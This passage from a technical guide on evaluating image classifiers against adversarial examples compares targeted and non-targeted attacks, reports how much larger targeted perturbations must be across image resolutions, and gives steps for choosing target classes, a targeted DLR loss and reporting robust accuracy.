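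The terms for choosing a target are also confusing. Lindqvist uses the usual three options from earlier work. In the "best case" the attacker tries every class and keeps the easiest, in the "average case" the class is random, and in the "worst case" it is the hardest. These names take the attacker's point of view, so defenders should worry about the best case. Kurakin and colleagues found that worst-case targets give weak attacks, as one would expect, since the hardest class is by definition the furthest away. This doesn't conflict with Croce and Hein, whose attack keeps any of the nine targets that works.

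### How much further a chosen class is

The extra distance to a chosen class matters for any defence that relies on distant classes being out of reach. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how this distance changes with image size. They shrank three collections of large pictures to four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, so that the content stayed the same. The collections were Food-30, with 30 kinds of food, VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture.

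They trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defences. For each dataset and resolution, they took the most robust network and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The square root of the ratio of two such figures gives the ratio of their ℓ2 distances. The table below gives the targeted distance as a multiple of the non-targeted one.

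| Dataset | Target class | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| | hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| VegSeed | average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| | hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| ResynthDB | average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| | hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

Targeted attacks always need larger perturbations than non-targeted ones, but even the hardest target class is never much more than two and a half times as far away as the nearest error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked individual pairs of source and target classes and found none for which a targeted attack was impractical.

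The multiple mostly falls as the images get larger. Food-30 is the clearest case, because the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four resolutions. On ResynthDB the multiple falls and then rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the perturbations there are so small that numerical noise distorts the multiple. The comparison also switches between three networks as the resolution changes, which could have the same effect. The researchers tuned the step size for the non-targeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one, so a better targeted search might narrow the gap further.

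They also report that the absolute gap shrinks with resolution on every dataset. This is true of the mean squared change per value, but a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, and the gap in ℓ2 length on Food-30 grows from about 1.7 to 3.2. The ratio is therefore the fairer comparison between resolutions.

A theorem in the same paper gives a possible reason for the trend. Suppose that every class occupies at least a share V₀ of the space of all possible images, and that each class's own images are spread out over that space without dense concentrations. Then nearly every image that is within ε of some error is also within ε + ε₀ of any chosen class, where

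ε₀ = √( ln(1/V₀) / π )

The proof uses ε as the distance in a general bound for non-targeted attacks, and adds ε₀ to get a bound for a chosen target. ε₀ does not depend on the number of input values, and is about 0.86 for V₀ = 0.1. If the mean squared change per value is 0.001, ε is 1.75 for a CIFAR-10 image, and ε₀ adds 49%. For a 400 × 400 pixel colour image, ε is 21.9, and ε₀ adds only 4%.

Real images don't meet the second condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space each class takes up and found that this share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of values grows. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend. With their measured figures, the earlier non-targeted bound they build on gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative, so the measured overhead is the better guide. At 400 pixels it averages 50% to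 97%, far more than 4%.

The measurements suggest that distance alone protects CMT's label pairs only weakly, although CMT's second output could make them harder to reach than an ordinary class. An evaluator whose targeted attack fails at the standard budget should therefore repeat it at two or three times that budget. If the attack still fails on nearly every image, its search probably needs more work.

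### Choosing the targets and reporting the results

The evaluator should begin with the system's final decision. A success is a wrong answer that the system gives and accepts, after any projection of dummy classes or check of label pairs. The targets then depend on the number of classes and on the defence:

1. With about ten classes, try every wrong class. At 100 steps each, this takes 900 gradients per image on CIFAR-10.
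2. With hundreds of classes, try the nine with the highest clean scores. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%, whereas trying all 999 would take 99,900 gradients per image.
3. Add a random sample of distant classes if the defence uses a landing pattern, because its designers will have guarded the nearby ones. In the first example, the detector covered B and the successful target was C.
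4. For label pairs, aim at each wrong class together with its partner.
5. Run the non-targeted attacks as well, and count an image as broken if any search succeeds.

The loss needs a small change for targeted search. The non-targeted DLR loss divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the target happens to be the third-largest, the numerator and denominator are both that same gap, so the loss is always −1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use

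targeted DLR = −( Z_y − Z_t ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 )

If the logits are 2.9 for cat, 2.4 for dog, 0.7 for truck and 0.3 for airplane, and the target is truck, the formula gives −2.2/2.4, or about −0.92. The value now changes as the truck logit approaches the cat logit. The formula needs at least four classes.

Evaluators should store the results for every image and every target so that they can use the totals to detect a weak search. Suppose a system with four classes classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and attacks with a given budget produce the following results.

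| Search | Images broken |
|---|---|
| Non-targeted | 26 |
| Nearest wrong class as target | 24 |
| Second-nearest | 9 |
| Furthest | 6 |
| Any of the three targets | 30 |
| Any search | 32 |

Robust accuracy is 90 − 32 = 58%, which is the figure to report for a non-targeted defence. The attack's average success rate over targets is 13 in 90, or 14%, and its rate for the hardest target is 7%. A reader who mistook either success rate for the chance of any error would think the system much safer than it is.

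The table also shows that both kinds of search are incomplete. The non-targeted attack failed on six images where a targeted attack succeeded. It also succeeded on two images where every targeted attack failed, although the model must have assigned each of those two to one of the three wrong classes. If either number is large, the evaluator should add steps or restarts before accepting the score. The two images on which only the non-targeted attack succeeded should also count towards the success rates for the classes the model assigned them to.

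Separate figures for each target are useful when some errors do more harm than others. The operator of a traffic-sign reader may care far more about a stop sign misread as a speed limit than about one speed limit misread as another. A claim about that one error can be stronger than the general claim, but it needs its own targeted test. The report should state the source class, target class and budget for that claim, and give the figure for any error next to it.
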